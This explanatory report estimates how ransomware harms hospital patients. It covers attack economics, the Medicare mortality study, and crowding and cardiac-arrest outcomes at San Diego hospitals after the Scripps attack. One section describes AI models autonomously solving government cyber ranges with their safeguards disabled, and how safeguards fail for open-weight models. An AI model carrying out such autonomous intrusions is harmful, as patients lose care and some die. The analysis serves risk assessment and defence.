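# How AI-Assisted Hacking Could Change the Harm Done by Hospital Ransomware

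## How ransomware harms hospital patients, and where AI could change that harm

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computer systems or data so that the attacker can demand payment for releasing them. When it hits a hospital, staff lose the electronic tools they use to look up allergies, read scans, order blood tests and call one another. They work with pen and paper until the systems return, a period known as downtime. Cancelled appointments are its most visible effect. Deaths caused by downtime are harder to identify because the patients were already ill, but researchers have begun to count them. AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks, so it matters which parts of this harm a better-equipped attacker could increase and which depend on the hospital.

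### From intrusion to recovery

A ransomware attack begins when someone gains access to the hospital's network. The attackers then widen their control of it, often copy data out, lock systems and send a ransom demand. The hospital has to contain the damage, decide whether to pay, and restore what it lost. Many victims notice nothing until the attackers' final steps, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency.

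On a Thursday in February 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center's telephones, network and Epic, its electronic health records software. The center closed its clinics across the state, as reported in WYSU's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026), but its hospitals stayed open. Staff worked on paper and cancelled elective procedures, according to TechTarget's *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack*, at a center that runs more than 30 clinics and the state's only Level 1 trauma center (the top grade for treating severe injuries). Eight days in, the center's head told staff that Epic would return the next day and the clinics would reopen on Monday. Woodward (2026), in *Cyberattack Update*, added that outside experts considered this fast, since recovery takes weeks or even months at some institutions.

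Hospitals cause some of the disruption themselves, with good reason, when they shut down computers in response to an attack. On 26 October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system told employees to switch off and unplug every desktop computer after it detected an attack. For about two hours it also diverted ambulances to other hospitals because it could not safely take their patients, and it suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, notes that a new gang claimed the attack but that the hospital did not say whether ransomware was involved. The outage was short, and most appointments were due to go ahead the next day. How long patients go without normal care depends on what the attackers reach, how quickly the hospital shuts down its computers, and how well it has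 prepared to restart them.

### Who attacks hospitals, and why

The people who carry out these attacks usually don't write the software. Under ransomware-as-a-service, the business model that the NCSC and NCA saw most often, a developer group supplies the ransomware, a web portal, a channel for negotiating with victims and a site for publishing stolen files. Its customers, called affiliates, obtain access to a victim and carry out the attack. Affiliates get most of the ransom because they do most of the work. The developers' share was about 45% until competition between groups pushed it down. Other criminals, called access brokers, gather ways into networks in bulk, work out which organisations they have got into and how much money each one has, and sell the best access on.

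Criminals who attack hospitals may not have set out to do so. According to the white paper, they gain most of their access without a particular organisation or sector in mind, then search the networks they can enter for victims who seem likely to pay. Some ransomware developers forbid their affiliates to lock hospital systems, but they enforce the rule unevenly, and often only after an affiliate has broken in.

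Criminals may be choosing which hospitals to attack. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compared 163 American general hospitals that were attacked between 2016 and 2021 with 4,368 that were not. The attacked hospitals had higher average revenue ($361 million against $222 million), were almost twice as likely to be major trauma centers (23.9% against 12.9%), and more often had an obstetric unit. They were also far less likely to be rural. The two groups had similarly advanced information technology. The researchers suggest that criminals may be picking hospitals that can afford a ransom and need to recover quickly, but they had no data on failed attempts, so they could not tell whether these hospitals were targeted or had weaker defences.

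Sifting by access brokers would produce much the same pattern, at least for revenue, because a large hospital looks from outside like any other large organisation with money. If that is the main mechanism, anything that gives criminals more access to networks in general will also give them access to more hospitals, even if none of them becomes more interested in healthcare.

### What fails, and how patients come to harm

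*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 case studies from 13 countries. The systems that failed included health records, telephones and pagers, digital medication systems, anaesthetic machines, radiology, laboratories, and patient and fetal monitors. Cancer departments lost the use of radiotherapy machines, and some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At a hospital in Dax, France, staff cancelled operations because they could no longer verify that surgical equipment was sterile.

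This evidence describes the kinds of harm well but is a poor guide to how common they are. Forty of the 59 studies are qualitative, and 184 of the 316 separate harms that the reviewers catalogued come from Reddit posts. Harms may also be undercounted, because hospitals log adverse events on the same computers that the attack has disabled.

Care gets worse inside an attacked hospital because doctors treat patients without their medical history, test results come late, and automatic checks for wrong doses stop working. One study in the review found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to pick it up later on the ward. McCarthy and colleagues, also covered in the review, found that the rate of pressure ulcers among hip-fracture patients rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% after it. In the most serious estimate, Neprash and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality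 (the share of admitted patients who die before discharge) rose by 34% to 38% during downtime. However, Zhao and colleagues compared years with and without an attack and found no difference in length of stay or mortality. Straw and colleagues suspect that such measures are too coarse. That is plausible, since a whole year's average would dilute an effect that lasted a few weeks, but it is also possible that the hospital coped.

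Patients who never reach the attacked hospital suffer from delays in care. For someone having a heart attack or a stroke, a longer ambulance journey can decide the outcome. In another study that the review covers, Neprash and colleagues found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away, in distance and travel time, when the attacked hospital was rural. Attacks can also delay planned care. After an attack in New Zealand, the number of patients waiting four months for elective surgery rose by 25%. If a cancelled scan would have shown a tumour, the harm may appear long after anyone has stopped tracking the attack's effects.

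Ransomware attacks also crowd nearby hospitals, which take in the diverted patients. Abouk and Powell found that emergency visits fell temporarily at attacked hospitals while visits and admissions rose at others nearby. Patients harmed by long waits in the nearby emergency departments are also victims of the attack, but a study of only the attacked hospital will miss them.

### Stolen data is a different harm

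Many attackers steal data as well as locking systems, and some only steal data. In data extortion, attackers demand payment not to publish stolen data, whether or not they also lock systems. Healthcare still faces both data extortion and attacks that deliberately interrupt care. The NCSC and NCA observed in 2023 that some groups preferred data extortion for healthcare, where privacy matters so much, whereas Straw and colleagues describe a shift towards deliberately interrupting care.

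Ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations exposed the personal health information of 42 million patients between 2016 and 2021, McGlave and colleagues report. But individuals tend to suffer more severe harm when attackers lock systems than when they steal and leak data, according to *Ransomware*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI based on interviews with victims and incident responders. Its researchers found no evidence that criminals systematically exploit the leaked data for fraud.

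Individual cases of data theft can still be terrible. One gang published photographs of undressed breast cancer patients from a Pennsylvania hospital network. In Finland, a hacker stole notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. These harms are grave, but they come from exposing private information rather than from disrupting care, as when a laboratory cannot return a blood test. Adding the two together would obscure both. An AI model that only made data theft easier could lead to millions more exposed records with almost no change in hospital deaths.

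### Counting the deaths

The harm from interrupted care breaks down into four factors:

**extra deaths per year = attempts × share that disrupt care × patients exposed per disruption × added risk of death per patient**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 200 attempts on hospitals a year, a tenth of these disrupt care, each disruption affects 1,000 patients, and each patient's risk of death rises by half a percentage point. That gives 200 × 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 100 extra deaths a year. The added risk has to be the absolute increase, in percentage points. If mortality rises from 3% to 4%, the absolute increase is one percentage point and the relative increase is a third, so using the relative figure would inflate the answer more than thirtyfold. "Patients exposed" covers people in the attacked hospital, people whose care the attack delays, and people in crowded emergency departments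 nearby. Their added risks differ, so a careful calculation estimates the deaths in each group separately and adds them up.

Attackers control the number of attempts more directly than any other factor. That number rises when more people have the necessary skill or when the same people work faster.

The share of attempted attacks that disrupt care depends on both attackers and defenders. An attacker must get far enough to lock something, and it must be something patients need. Nearly 75% of known ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected care in some way, as McGlave and colleagues note. Attackers who already get as far as launching the ransomware therefore have little left to gain, since going from 75% to 100% would add only a third to the number of disruptions. The room for growth is among attempts that currently fail before that point, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

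The number of patients exposed to each disruption depends on the size of the organization attacked and how long its systems are down. Attackers influence both, most of all when they hit a supplier that many hospitals share. But hospitals control their own backups and rehearsed recovery plans, which can cut downtime from weeks to days.

The added risk per patient depends mainly on the hospital's circumstances, including how sick its patients are, how far away the next hospital is, and whether staff can work on paper. The review found that working on paper was hardest for junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems. Attackers can raise the risk mainly by disabling several systems at once, since Straw and colleagues argue that this causes the worst harms.

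The factors also interact. For example, many new, unskilled attackers could double the number of attempts but lower the share that succeed, so deaths might barely change.

### What an AI model adds

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with an AI model than with the other tools available. If a novice could have done the same with a search engine, the uplift is zero, however impressive the model's answer. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more intense, and that criminals would sell AI tools as a service, giving novices uplift "from a low base". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was contributing to the speed and scale of attacks but that its effect on their frequency was unknown, partly because better detection also increases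 the number of recorded attacks. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, which lowers the share of attempts that succeed.

Uplift describes a model that helps a person, who must still spend time on each attack. If a model can carry out the whole attack alone, human labour is no longer the limit, and a criminal can run as many attacks at once as the computing budget allows. The rest of the business is harder to scale, because someone must still collect and launder the money, and few victims pay. But the downtime harms patients whether or not a ransom is paid.

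One of the two ways researchers track this independence is by measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. On security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, it would succeed about four times in five. The institute limits how much text a model may process per task to keep results comparable, so the results understate what models can do.

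A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people can safely test attack and defence. Solving one takes a long chain of steps, whereas a time-horizon task may need only one skill. The institute's early ranges were small, undefended networks that the model could already access at the start, so they did not test the first stage of an attack, which is getting in. Its hardest range has stronger security. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models solved this range without human help in tests with their safeguards disabled. In 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. A result in a simulation does not disprove that forecast, but the NCSC responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’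 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Developers use safeguards, such as misuse filters and account bans, to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Because of these safeguards, a criminal may get less help from a model than it could give in a test. Safeguards fail for an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, because the user can work offline, and Bengio and colleagues point out that no provider can monitor that use. Many developers have also set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which they commit to act, for instance by adding safeguards before release. Such a commitment protects hospitals only until an open-weight model reaches the same level.

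## The Medicare study of patients in attacked hospitals

The added risk of death per patient is the hardest to observe of the four factors in the death toll. People die in hospitals every week, and a single hospital has too few deaths in a fortnight for anyone to distinguish an unusual rise from normal variation. The best estimate comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which pooled 74 attacks on American hospitals to examine whether patients already admitted when the ransomware struck died there more often than they otherwise would have.

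The Medicare study found that patients in attacked hospitals died more often. This result was not certain in advance, because American hospitals provide a good deal of care that doesn't improve anyone's health. A hospital that loses its scanners for a week may lose some scans that its patients didn't need. An earlier manuscript of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, cites work by Jena and colleagues on patients with acute heart conditions who arrived while senior cardiologists were away at national meetings. Those patients got less intensive treatment and died no more often. By contrast, Gruber and Kleiner found that deaths rose sharply when hospital nurses went on strike.

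### The attacks and the patients

The University of Minnesota team built the Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits database (THREAT) because nobody had kept a systematic list of ransomware attacks on American healthcare. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) describes the database. The team began with breaches recorded by HackNotice, a company that searches news sites, public registers and the forums where criminals advertise stolen data. They matched these to the federal government's register of health data breaches, then read press releases, letters to patients and local news to see whether each case involved ransomware and whether it had disrupted care.

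THREAT contains 374 attacks between 2016 and 2021. The annual number rose from 43 to 91 over that period, and more than half of the attacks hit clinics. The researchers found evidence of disrupted care in 166 attacks, nearly always because electronic systems were down, and of ambulance diversion in only 16. In the 99 cases where they could establish how long the disruption lasted, the average was 15.8 days. The 2022 paper counts 82 attacks that involved a hospital. The Medicare study uses 74, which hit 163 hospitals. Its number is probably lower because it includes only general hospitals that treat acute illness.

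Some attacks are missing from THREAT. Of the 374 it includes, 84 had no entry in the federal register, and other attacks may not appear in any source. The team thinks the missing attacks were mostly on small organisations or were cases in which the victim quickly paid. If so, THREAT over-represents attacks that caused visible trouble, and the average harm per recorded attack is probably higher than the average across all attacks.

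The researchers got their patient data from Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. They used all the claims from fee-for-service Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly. A claim shows when a patient entered and left the hospital, what the hospital treated, and whether the patient left alive. Each hospital has a Medicare number, so the researchers could match every attack to the claims of the hospitals it hit. Using claims avoids the gaps in hospitals' own logs of adverse events.

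### Why the timing of attacks reveals their effect

Neprash got the idea in 2021 from a podcast on which Karen Sprenger, a ransomware negotiator, explained that attackers look for a weakness and come in when they find one. Neprash told Tradeoffs (2023) that she took this to mean nobody could predict where or when an attack would happen. If a hospital knew an attack was coming, it could postpone operations and send its frailest patients elsewhere, and any later difference in deaths might reflect those choices. When nobody knows, the patients in the hospital that day are there for ordinary reasons, so they are exposed to the attack by chance, much as they would be in a randomized trial.

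The study requires only the timing of attacks to be close to random, not the choice of hospital. McGlave and colleagues showed that attacked hospitals tend to be richer and less rural, so a plain comparison of death rates at attacked and unattacked hospitals would mislead. *Hacked to Pieces?* reports in its appendix that none of ten features of a hospital's previous week, including its admissions, revenue, deaths and readmissions, predicted the week of the attack.

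The researchers take everyone admitted to an attacked hospital in the five weeks before the attack. They compare the death rate of patients who were still there on the day the hospital discovered the attack with that of patients whose stay had ended by then. The first group would have a higher death rate even without an attack, because people with long stays tend to be sicker. So the researchers measure the same difference, on the same date, at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtract it.

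The appendix reports that at the comparison hospitals, in-hospital mortality was 2.77 percentage points higher among patients who were still in the hospital on the date of the attack than among patients whose stay was over. At attacked hospitals the gap was 3.95 points. The difference between the two gaps, 1.18 points, is the estimated effect of the attack. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Adjusting for age, sex, race, chronic illness, diagnosis, intensive care and other features of each stay changes the estimate to 1.27 points. This small change is reassuring because the adjustment should have shrunk the estimate if attacked hospitals had merely happened to hold unusually sick patients that day.

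Using the same date for both groups of hospitals also controls for the day of the week. Attacks are not spread evenly across the week, and Sprenger told Tradeoffs that people in her field talk about "Forensic Fridays" because so many cases come in then. If patients fare worse at weekends, they do so in both groups, so the subtraction removes the effect. It also removes most of the effect of a national wave of COVID-19 for the same reason.

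The researchers compared the attacked hospitals with two separate sets of hospitals. The first was unattacked hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's own referral region, the area within which patients usually travel for specialist care. Hospitals inside the region were left out because they take in the diverted patients. The second was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. Because criminals eventually got into these hospitals too, they differ from the attacked ones mainly in when the attack happened. However, most of the attacks fell in 2020 and 2021, near the end of the data, so the latest attacks had few later-attacked hospitals to serve as comparisons.

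### Fewer patients and fewer scans

Hospital volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In California, the return to normal took up to eight weeks, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*.

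In the earlier manuscript, McGlave and colleagues give more detail on the first week. Attacked hospitals treated 26.2% fewer emergency patients who came by ambulance, which fits with ambulance diversion. Their Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44.1%, the most of any outpatient service, though staff may have carried out some scans that they never managed to bill for. The whole fall in admissions came from unplanned ones, which is surprising because hospitals usually announce cancelled operations. The share of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 1.71 percentage points, or 11.6%.

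The number of clinicians providing services at attacked hospitals did not change, while the number of patients fell, so an ordinary staff shortage is unlikely to have caused any extra deaths. Missing information, missing equipment and the time that staff lose to working on paper are more likely causes.

### How many more patients died

The study reports that in-hospital mortality rose by 34% to 38% among patients already admitted when the attack began. In the appendix, the increase was 1.27 percentage points compared with matched hospitals in the same state, which is 34% of the average of 3.74%. Compared with hospitals attacked later, it was 1.40 points, or 38% of the average of 3.64%. If attacks had no effect, differences this large would arise less than one time in a hundred.

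The earlier manuscript's results were less certain. Its same-state comparison showed a difference of 0.77 percentage points (P=0.07), which most researchers would call suggestive, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The comparison with later-attacked hospitals already showed a difference of 1.2 points.

| Version and patients | Comparison hospitals | Added in-hospital mortality, percentage points | Relative increase |
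|---|---|---|---|
| Published article, already admitted | Matched, same state | 1.27 | 34% |
| Published article, already admitted | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |
| Earlier manuscript, already admitted | Same state | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| Earlier manuscript, already admitted | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36.0% |
| Earlier manuscript, 31 most severe attacks | Same state | 1.28 | 35.9% |
| Earlier manuscript, 31 most severe attacks | Attacked later | 1.87 | 55.3% |
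| Earlier manuscript, Black patients | Both sets | 2.20 to 2.27 | 61.8% to 73.0% |
| Earlier manuscript, admitted in the first week | Both sets | 0.43 to 0.54 | 12.6% to 14.5% |

The most visible change between the versions is in the same-state comparison group. The manuscript used all same-state hospitals outside the referral region, including many small rural ones, while the published article used only those that most resembled the attacked hospitals. In 2019, 28.2% of the full set were "critical access" hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly remote ones, compared with 20.4% of the matched set and 6.8% of the attacked hospitals. Matching was a sensible improvement, but the estimate grew by two thirds when the comparison group changed, so it deserves some caution. The comparison with later-attacked hospitals is the better guide because its estimate changed much less and doesn't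 depend on a choice of which characteristics to match. That estimate was an increase of 1.2 to 1.4 points throughout.

The percentages also overstate the relative increase in risk for the patients concerned. They divide the added risk by the average mortality in the sample, but patients who are in the hospital on any given day are sicker than the average admission. Their unadjusted in-hospital mortality was 2 to 3 points higher even without an attack, which puts their ordinary risk at around 6%. The absolute increase is still 1.3 points, but relative to that risk it is a rise of a little over a fifth.

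Patients admitted during the first week of an attack also died more often, by about half a percentage point. This increase is harder to interpret because the hospital and ambulance services influence who is admitted once an attack has begun, so the mix of patients is no longer a matter of chance.

### Severe attacks and Black patients

If ransomware causes deaths by interrupting care, attacks that interrupt more care should cause more deaths. The earlier manuscript separately analyzes 31 attacks in which news coverage documented ambulance diversion or delays to scheduled care. Mortality among patients already in those hospitals rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points, about 1.5 times the increase across all attacks, or slightly more.

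The pattern is expected and supports a causal reading, but it doesn't establish how much worse a severe attack is. The standard error on the lower figure is 0.53 points, so the data are compatible with an effect between roughly 0.2 and 2.3 points, a range that easily includes the estimate for all attacks. Sorting by news coverage is also crude, because a large city hospital gets more coverage than a small one with the same outage.

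In-hospital mortality rose most among Black patients, by 2.20 to 2.27 points. That was nearly twice the increase for all patients when the comparison was with hospitals attacked later, and nearly three times when it was with hospitals in the same state. McGlave and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that Black patients' health suffers more than white patients' when hospitals are overstretched. Some of that research traced the gap to biased decisions by clinicians and to the way hospitals share out scarce resources. An outage could plausibly make both worse, since staff without records have to rely more on judgement. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because these patients are a subgroup in a study that already rests on few attacks. The published abstract and appendix do not give mortality figures for Black patients or for severe attacks.

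### The missing effect at 30 days

In the earlier manuscript, deaths in hospital rose, but deaths within 30 days and readmissions did not clearly rise. The 30-day measure covers the same patients, including those who died in hospital, so extra deaths in hospital should raise it too. It rose by only 0.17 percentage points relative to hospitals in the same state and 0.29 points relative to hospitals attacked later, from a base of about 6%. In the severe attacks, it rose by 0.26 to 0.52 points. The appendix to the published version estimates the effect only on deaths in hospital.

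Noise could account for this. The standard error on the 0.17 is 0.51 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 1.2. That range includes the full in-hospital effect of 0.77 points. The study did not find an increase at 30 days, but it was not precise enough to rule one out.

Attacks may also have brought forward deaths that were close anyway. For example, a patient who would have died two weeks later might die in the first week because a drug came late or nobody noticed an abnormal test result. Such cases would raise in-hospital deaths without changing the total at the end of the month. These patients are still harmed, but they lose days or weeks of life rather than the years the headline figure might suggest.

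A less alarming possibility is that the attacks kept some dying patients in hospital without shortening their lives. Many dying patients leave hospital for a hospice, a nursing home or their own home. Arranging that takes records, telephone calls and prescriptions, and an outage slows all of them down. If the arrangements stall, the patient dies on the ward and counts as an in-hospital death. Figures on length of stay would help to test this, but the manuscript includes them only for patients who went home.

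The researchers can at least rule out that hospitals inflated the death rate by sending healthier patients home, because they fixed the study group on the day of the attack and still counted anyone who left early as a survivor.

Taken at face value, the manuscript's figures imply that the number of extra deaths a month later was only about a quarter of the number in hospital. The estimates are far too imprecise to rely on that fraction, but they are a reason to read the in-hospital result as a measure of deaths in hospital during an attack, without assuming that each of those patients would otherwise have recovered.

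### How far the result reaches

The published analysis covers about 278,000 admissions in one comparison and 1.4 million in the other, but patients in the same attack go through the same outage, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The effective sample size is closer to 74, the number of attacks, than to a million, and the researchers calculate their standard errors by attack for this reason. Those standard errors can still be too small when the groups are few or very unequal in size, and here two attacks account for 33 of the 163 hospitals. When Neprash and colleagues leave out the attacks on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, two large hospital groups, the increase is 1.15 points in one comparison and 1.26 in the other. The finding evidently doesn't depend on one or two large attacks, but it does get weaker without them, since the 1.15-point estimate is significant only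 at the 10% level.

Nearly all the patients were old, and none were in the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of fee-for-service Medicare. Children and women in labour face different dangers in an outage. Most younger patients have a much lower risk of dying to begin with, so the same relative increase would mean fewer extra deaths per hundred patients.

The data also stop in 2021. Hospitals in 2020 and 2021 were coping with COVID-19, and an outage may have led to more deaths then than it would in a calmer year. Since then, hospitals have had time to rehearse working on paper, but they have also come to depend on more software. Neprash told Tradeoffs in 2023 that updating the research was one of her two priorities. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that her team has won $2.4 million from the National Institutes of Health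 to study the longer-term effects on rural hospitals and on those that serve poorer patients. The team will also survey doctors who have worked through an attack to learn what helped.

### From percentages to deaths

If ransomware struck a hospital with 100 fee-for-service Medicare patients in its beds, about six of them would die before discharge even without the attack. Based on the published estimates, the attack would add 1.3 or 1.4 deaths, with statistical uncertainty from about 0.4 to 2.3. Based on the earlier manuscript, it would add 0.8 to 1.2 deaths if the attack were average and 1.3 to 1.9 if it were severe.

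This is the value to use for the added risk per patient when calculating deaths per year, but only for patients in the hospital when the attack begins. Applying it to everyone the hospital treats over several weeks of downtime would overstate the number of deaths, because the estimate for patients who arrive later is less than half as large and much less certain.

The researchers estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients nationwide from 2016 to 2021 (SecureWorld, 2024). The healthcare email company Paubox attributes this range to an earlier working version of the study. The manuscript's two estimates match the range almost exactly if about 5,450 fee-for-service patients were in the attacked hospitals when the ransomware struck, since 0.77% of 5,450 is 42 and 1.23%, the unrounded figure for the second comparison, is 67. That would be about 33 patients per hospital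 and, on average, less than half an extra death at each, which is too few for any hospital to detect in its own figures. With the published estimates of 1.27 and 1.40 points, the same calculation gives 69 to 76 deaths.

A witness urging Congress to act against ransomware gangs went much further, citing at least 47 deaths from a University of Minnesota study and saying that the toll was "almost certainly in the hundreds today", according to Paubox. That may well be right, given how many more attacks there have been since 2021, but it is an extrapolation.

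If the range was calculated this way, it undercounts the people who died in hospital because of an attack, since it leaves out younger patients, older people with private plans, and anyone admitted after the attack began. Some of the patients it counts, though, may have been so ill that they would have died within days or weeks anyway. The study found no rise in mortality among patients in neighbouring hospitals, but it compared only admitted patients, so it could miss people who died in the ambulance or emergency department after a longer journey.

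## The 2021 San Diego attack and deaths linked to delayed care

On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, a San Diego group whose four acute hospitals handle about a quarter of the region's inpatient stays. Scripps lost access to its electronic health records and imaging systems, staff switched to paper, and ambulances took emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. Scripps later said it had taken its own network down to prevent further damage and brought it back in stages, according to Michigan Public's *Cyberattacks on hospitals 'should be considered a regional disaster,' researchers find* (2023).

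Some of those patients went to UC San Diego Health, which runs two hospitals, each less than a mile from a Scripps hospital. Its own computers worked normally throughout, so if the attack made care there worse, the cause was the extra patients rather than missing records or screens. That makes it a good place to look for harm at hospitals the hackers did not attack.

### Crowding next door

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to UC San Diego's two emergency departments. It compared the four weeks before the attack on Scripps, the four weeks of disruption, and the four weeks after Scripps recovered.

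| Both emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median time in the department before admission, minutes | 614 | 822 | 680 |
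| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

(The paper labels the ambulance and walk-out figures as averages, but they only make sense as four-week totals.)

Visits rose by 925, and ambulance arrivals accounted for two thirds of the increase. Most patients spent only about ten more minutes in the waiting room, but those who needed a hospital bed spent a median of three and a half hours longer in the emergency department. The share of visits that ended with the patient leaving unseen rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Nobody knows what happened to those patients, though the number of patients who returned to UC San Diego within a week did not rise significantly.

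UC San Diego also turned ambulances away. It declared an internal disaster when the attack began, which let it divert ambulances without the two-hourly review that the county normally required. The combined time that San Diego County hospitals spent on diversion rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47. An ambulance that could not go to Scripps might therefore be turned away from the next hospital too.

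Confirmed strokes more than doubled, but the department treated them as fast as before. The median time from arrival to brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack, and patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug got it about as quickly. Staff evidently prioritized their most urgent cases. But these times are measured from arrival, so they don't include the time a stroke patient lost if the ambulance had to pass a closed hospital.

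The attack may not have caused all of the increase in visits. In the four weeks after Scripps recovered, UC San Diego saw almost 10% more patients a day than it had in April, and the difference between that level and the level during the attack could be due to chance. An ordinary spring increase would look much the same. Ambulance arrivals and strokes are better evidence of the attack's effect because they rose during the attack and fell when it ended. Dameff and colleagues had no data from the county's two other large hospital groups, so they could not check whether the same thing happened there.

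### Cardiac arrests during the attack

A crowded emergency department does not necessarily harm patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024) pointed out that neither this study nor a later one covering all of California measured whether patients ended up worse off. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) did measure this for cardiac arrest patients. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping and brain damage begins within minutes, so if delay harms any patients, it should harm these.

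The study covers the same two hospitals and the same twelve weeks. It includes 78 arrests, of which 44 happened outside hospital.

| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Heartbeat restored | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Left hospital alive | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Survived with a good neurological outcome | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A good neurological outcome means one of the two best grades on a standard scale of brain function, roughly that the person can live independently. The share of patients who achieved it fell from 40% (4 of 10 patients) to 4.5% (1 of 22), then recovered to about 42% (5 of 12).

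If the true rate of good recovery had not changed, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between four in ten and one in 22 about 2% of the time. That is statistically significant, but only narrowly. If one more of the 22 patients had recovered well, the figure would have been about 6%, above the usual 5% cutoff. The plausible ranges are also very wide. Four in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and one in 22 with any rate up to 23%.

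Outcomes recovered after the attack, which makes the finding more credible than the first comparison alone. In the periods before and after the attack combined, nine of 22 patients had good outcomes, compared with one of 22 during it. A gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. So outcomes probably did get worse, but the ninefold drop is an unreliable estimate of how much. The fall in survival itself, from 40% to 18%, was not statistically significant.

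Besides chance, a difference in the patients could also explain the result. Pham and colleagues used about four years of records to forecast how many out-of-hospital cardiac arrests the two hospitals would see in May 2021. They forecast 12, but the hospitals saw 24. Across the county, such arrests rose only from 225 to 258, which could be ordinary variation, so most of the additional patients were probably people ambulances would normally have taken to another hospital.

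Some heart rhythms respond to an electric shock, and patients who have one when the crew or doctors first check survive much more often. Counting arrests inside and outside hospital together, 21% of patients had such a rhythm during the attack, compared with 33% before and 47% after. The attack month may have brought less survivable cases, or delay may have made them less survivable, since a treatable rhythm fades if nobody treats it. Ambulance times and records of whether a bystander gave chest compressions would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not have complete data on either.

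They suggest that the attack could have done the damage by lengthening ambulance journeys and overstretching staff. For the first, they cite research on American marathons, which also slow ambulances and raise 30-day mortality. As for staff, on an average day during the attack, 25 admitted patients were waiting in the emergency departments for a bed, up from 14.5, and the intensive care units held 77 patients, up from 67.

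Good outcomes also fell among patients whose cardiac arrests happened inside the hospitals, from four in 11 to one in 16, and then rose to four in seven. These patients had no ambulance journey, so if the fall was real, crowding is the more likely cause. With so few patients, the fall may have been due to chance.

### Why the Medicare study found no extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals

The Medicare study by Neprash and colleagues also covered hospitals near the attacked ones. In-hospital mortality at the nearest unattacked hospital rose by 0.03 percentage points, from a base of about 4%, and across all unattacked hospitals in the same referral region it rose by 0.13 points. Neither change is distinguishable from zero.

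The regional estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of much more than 0.4 points. The estimate for the nearest hospital, where spillover should be worst, is much less precise. It is compatible with a rise of 0.9 points, not far below the 1.3 or 1.4 points that the study found at attacked hospitals.

The two studies followed different patients. The Medicare patients were already in neighbouring hospitals when the attack began, with a doctor and a working chart, whereas most of the San Diego patients who did badly were still at home when their hearts stopped. An earlier manuscript by McGlave and colleagues also included a more similar group, patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week of an attack, and found no extra deaths among them either. But it would have missed patients who died in the emergency department, because they were never admitted. Many of the San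 Diego patients would also have been too young for Medicare, as their average age during the attack was 62.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Four of the 22 San Diego patients left hospital alive during the attack, three of them with serious brain damage, but a mortality study would count all four as survivors.

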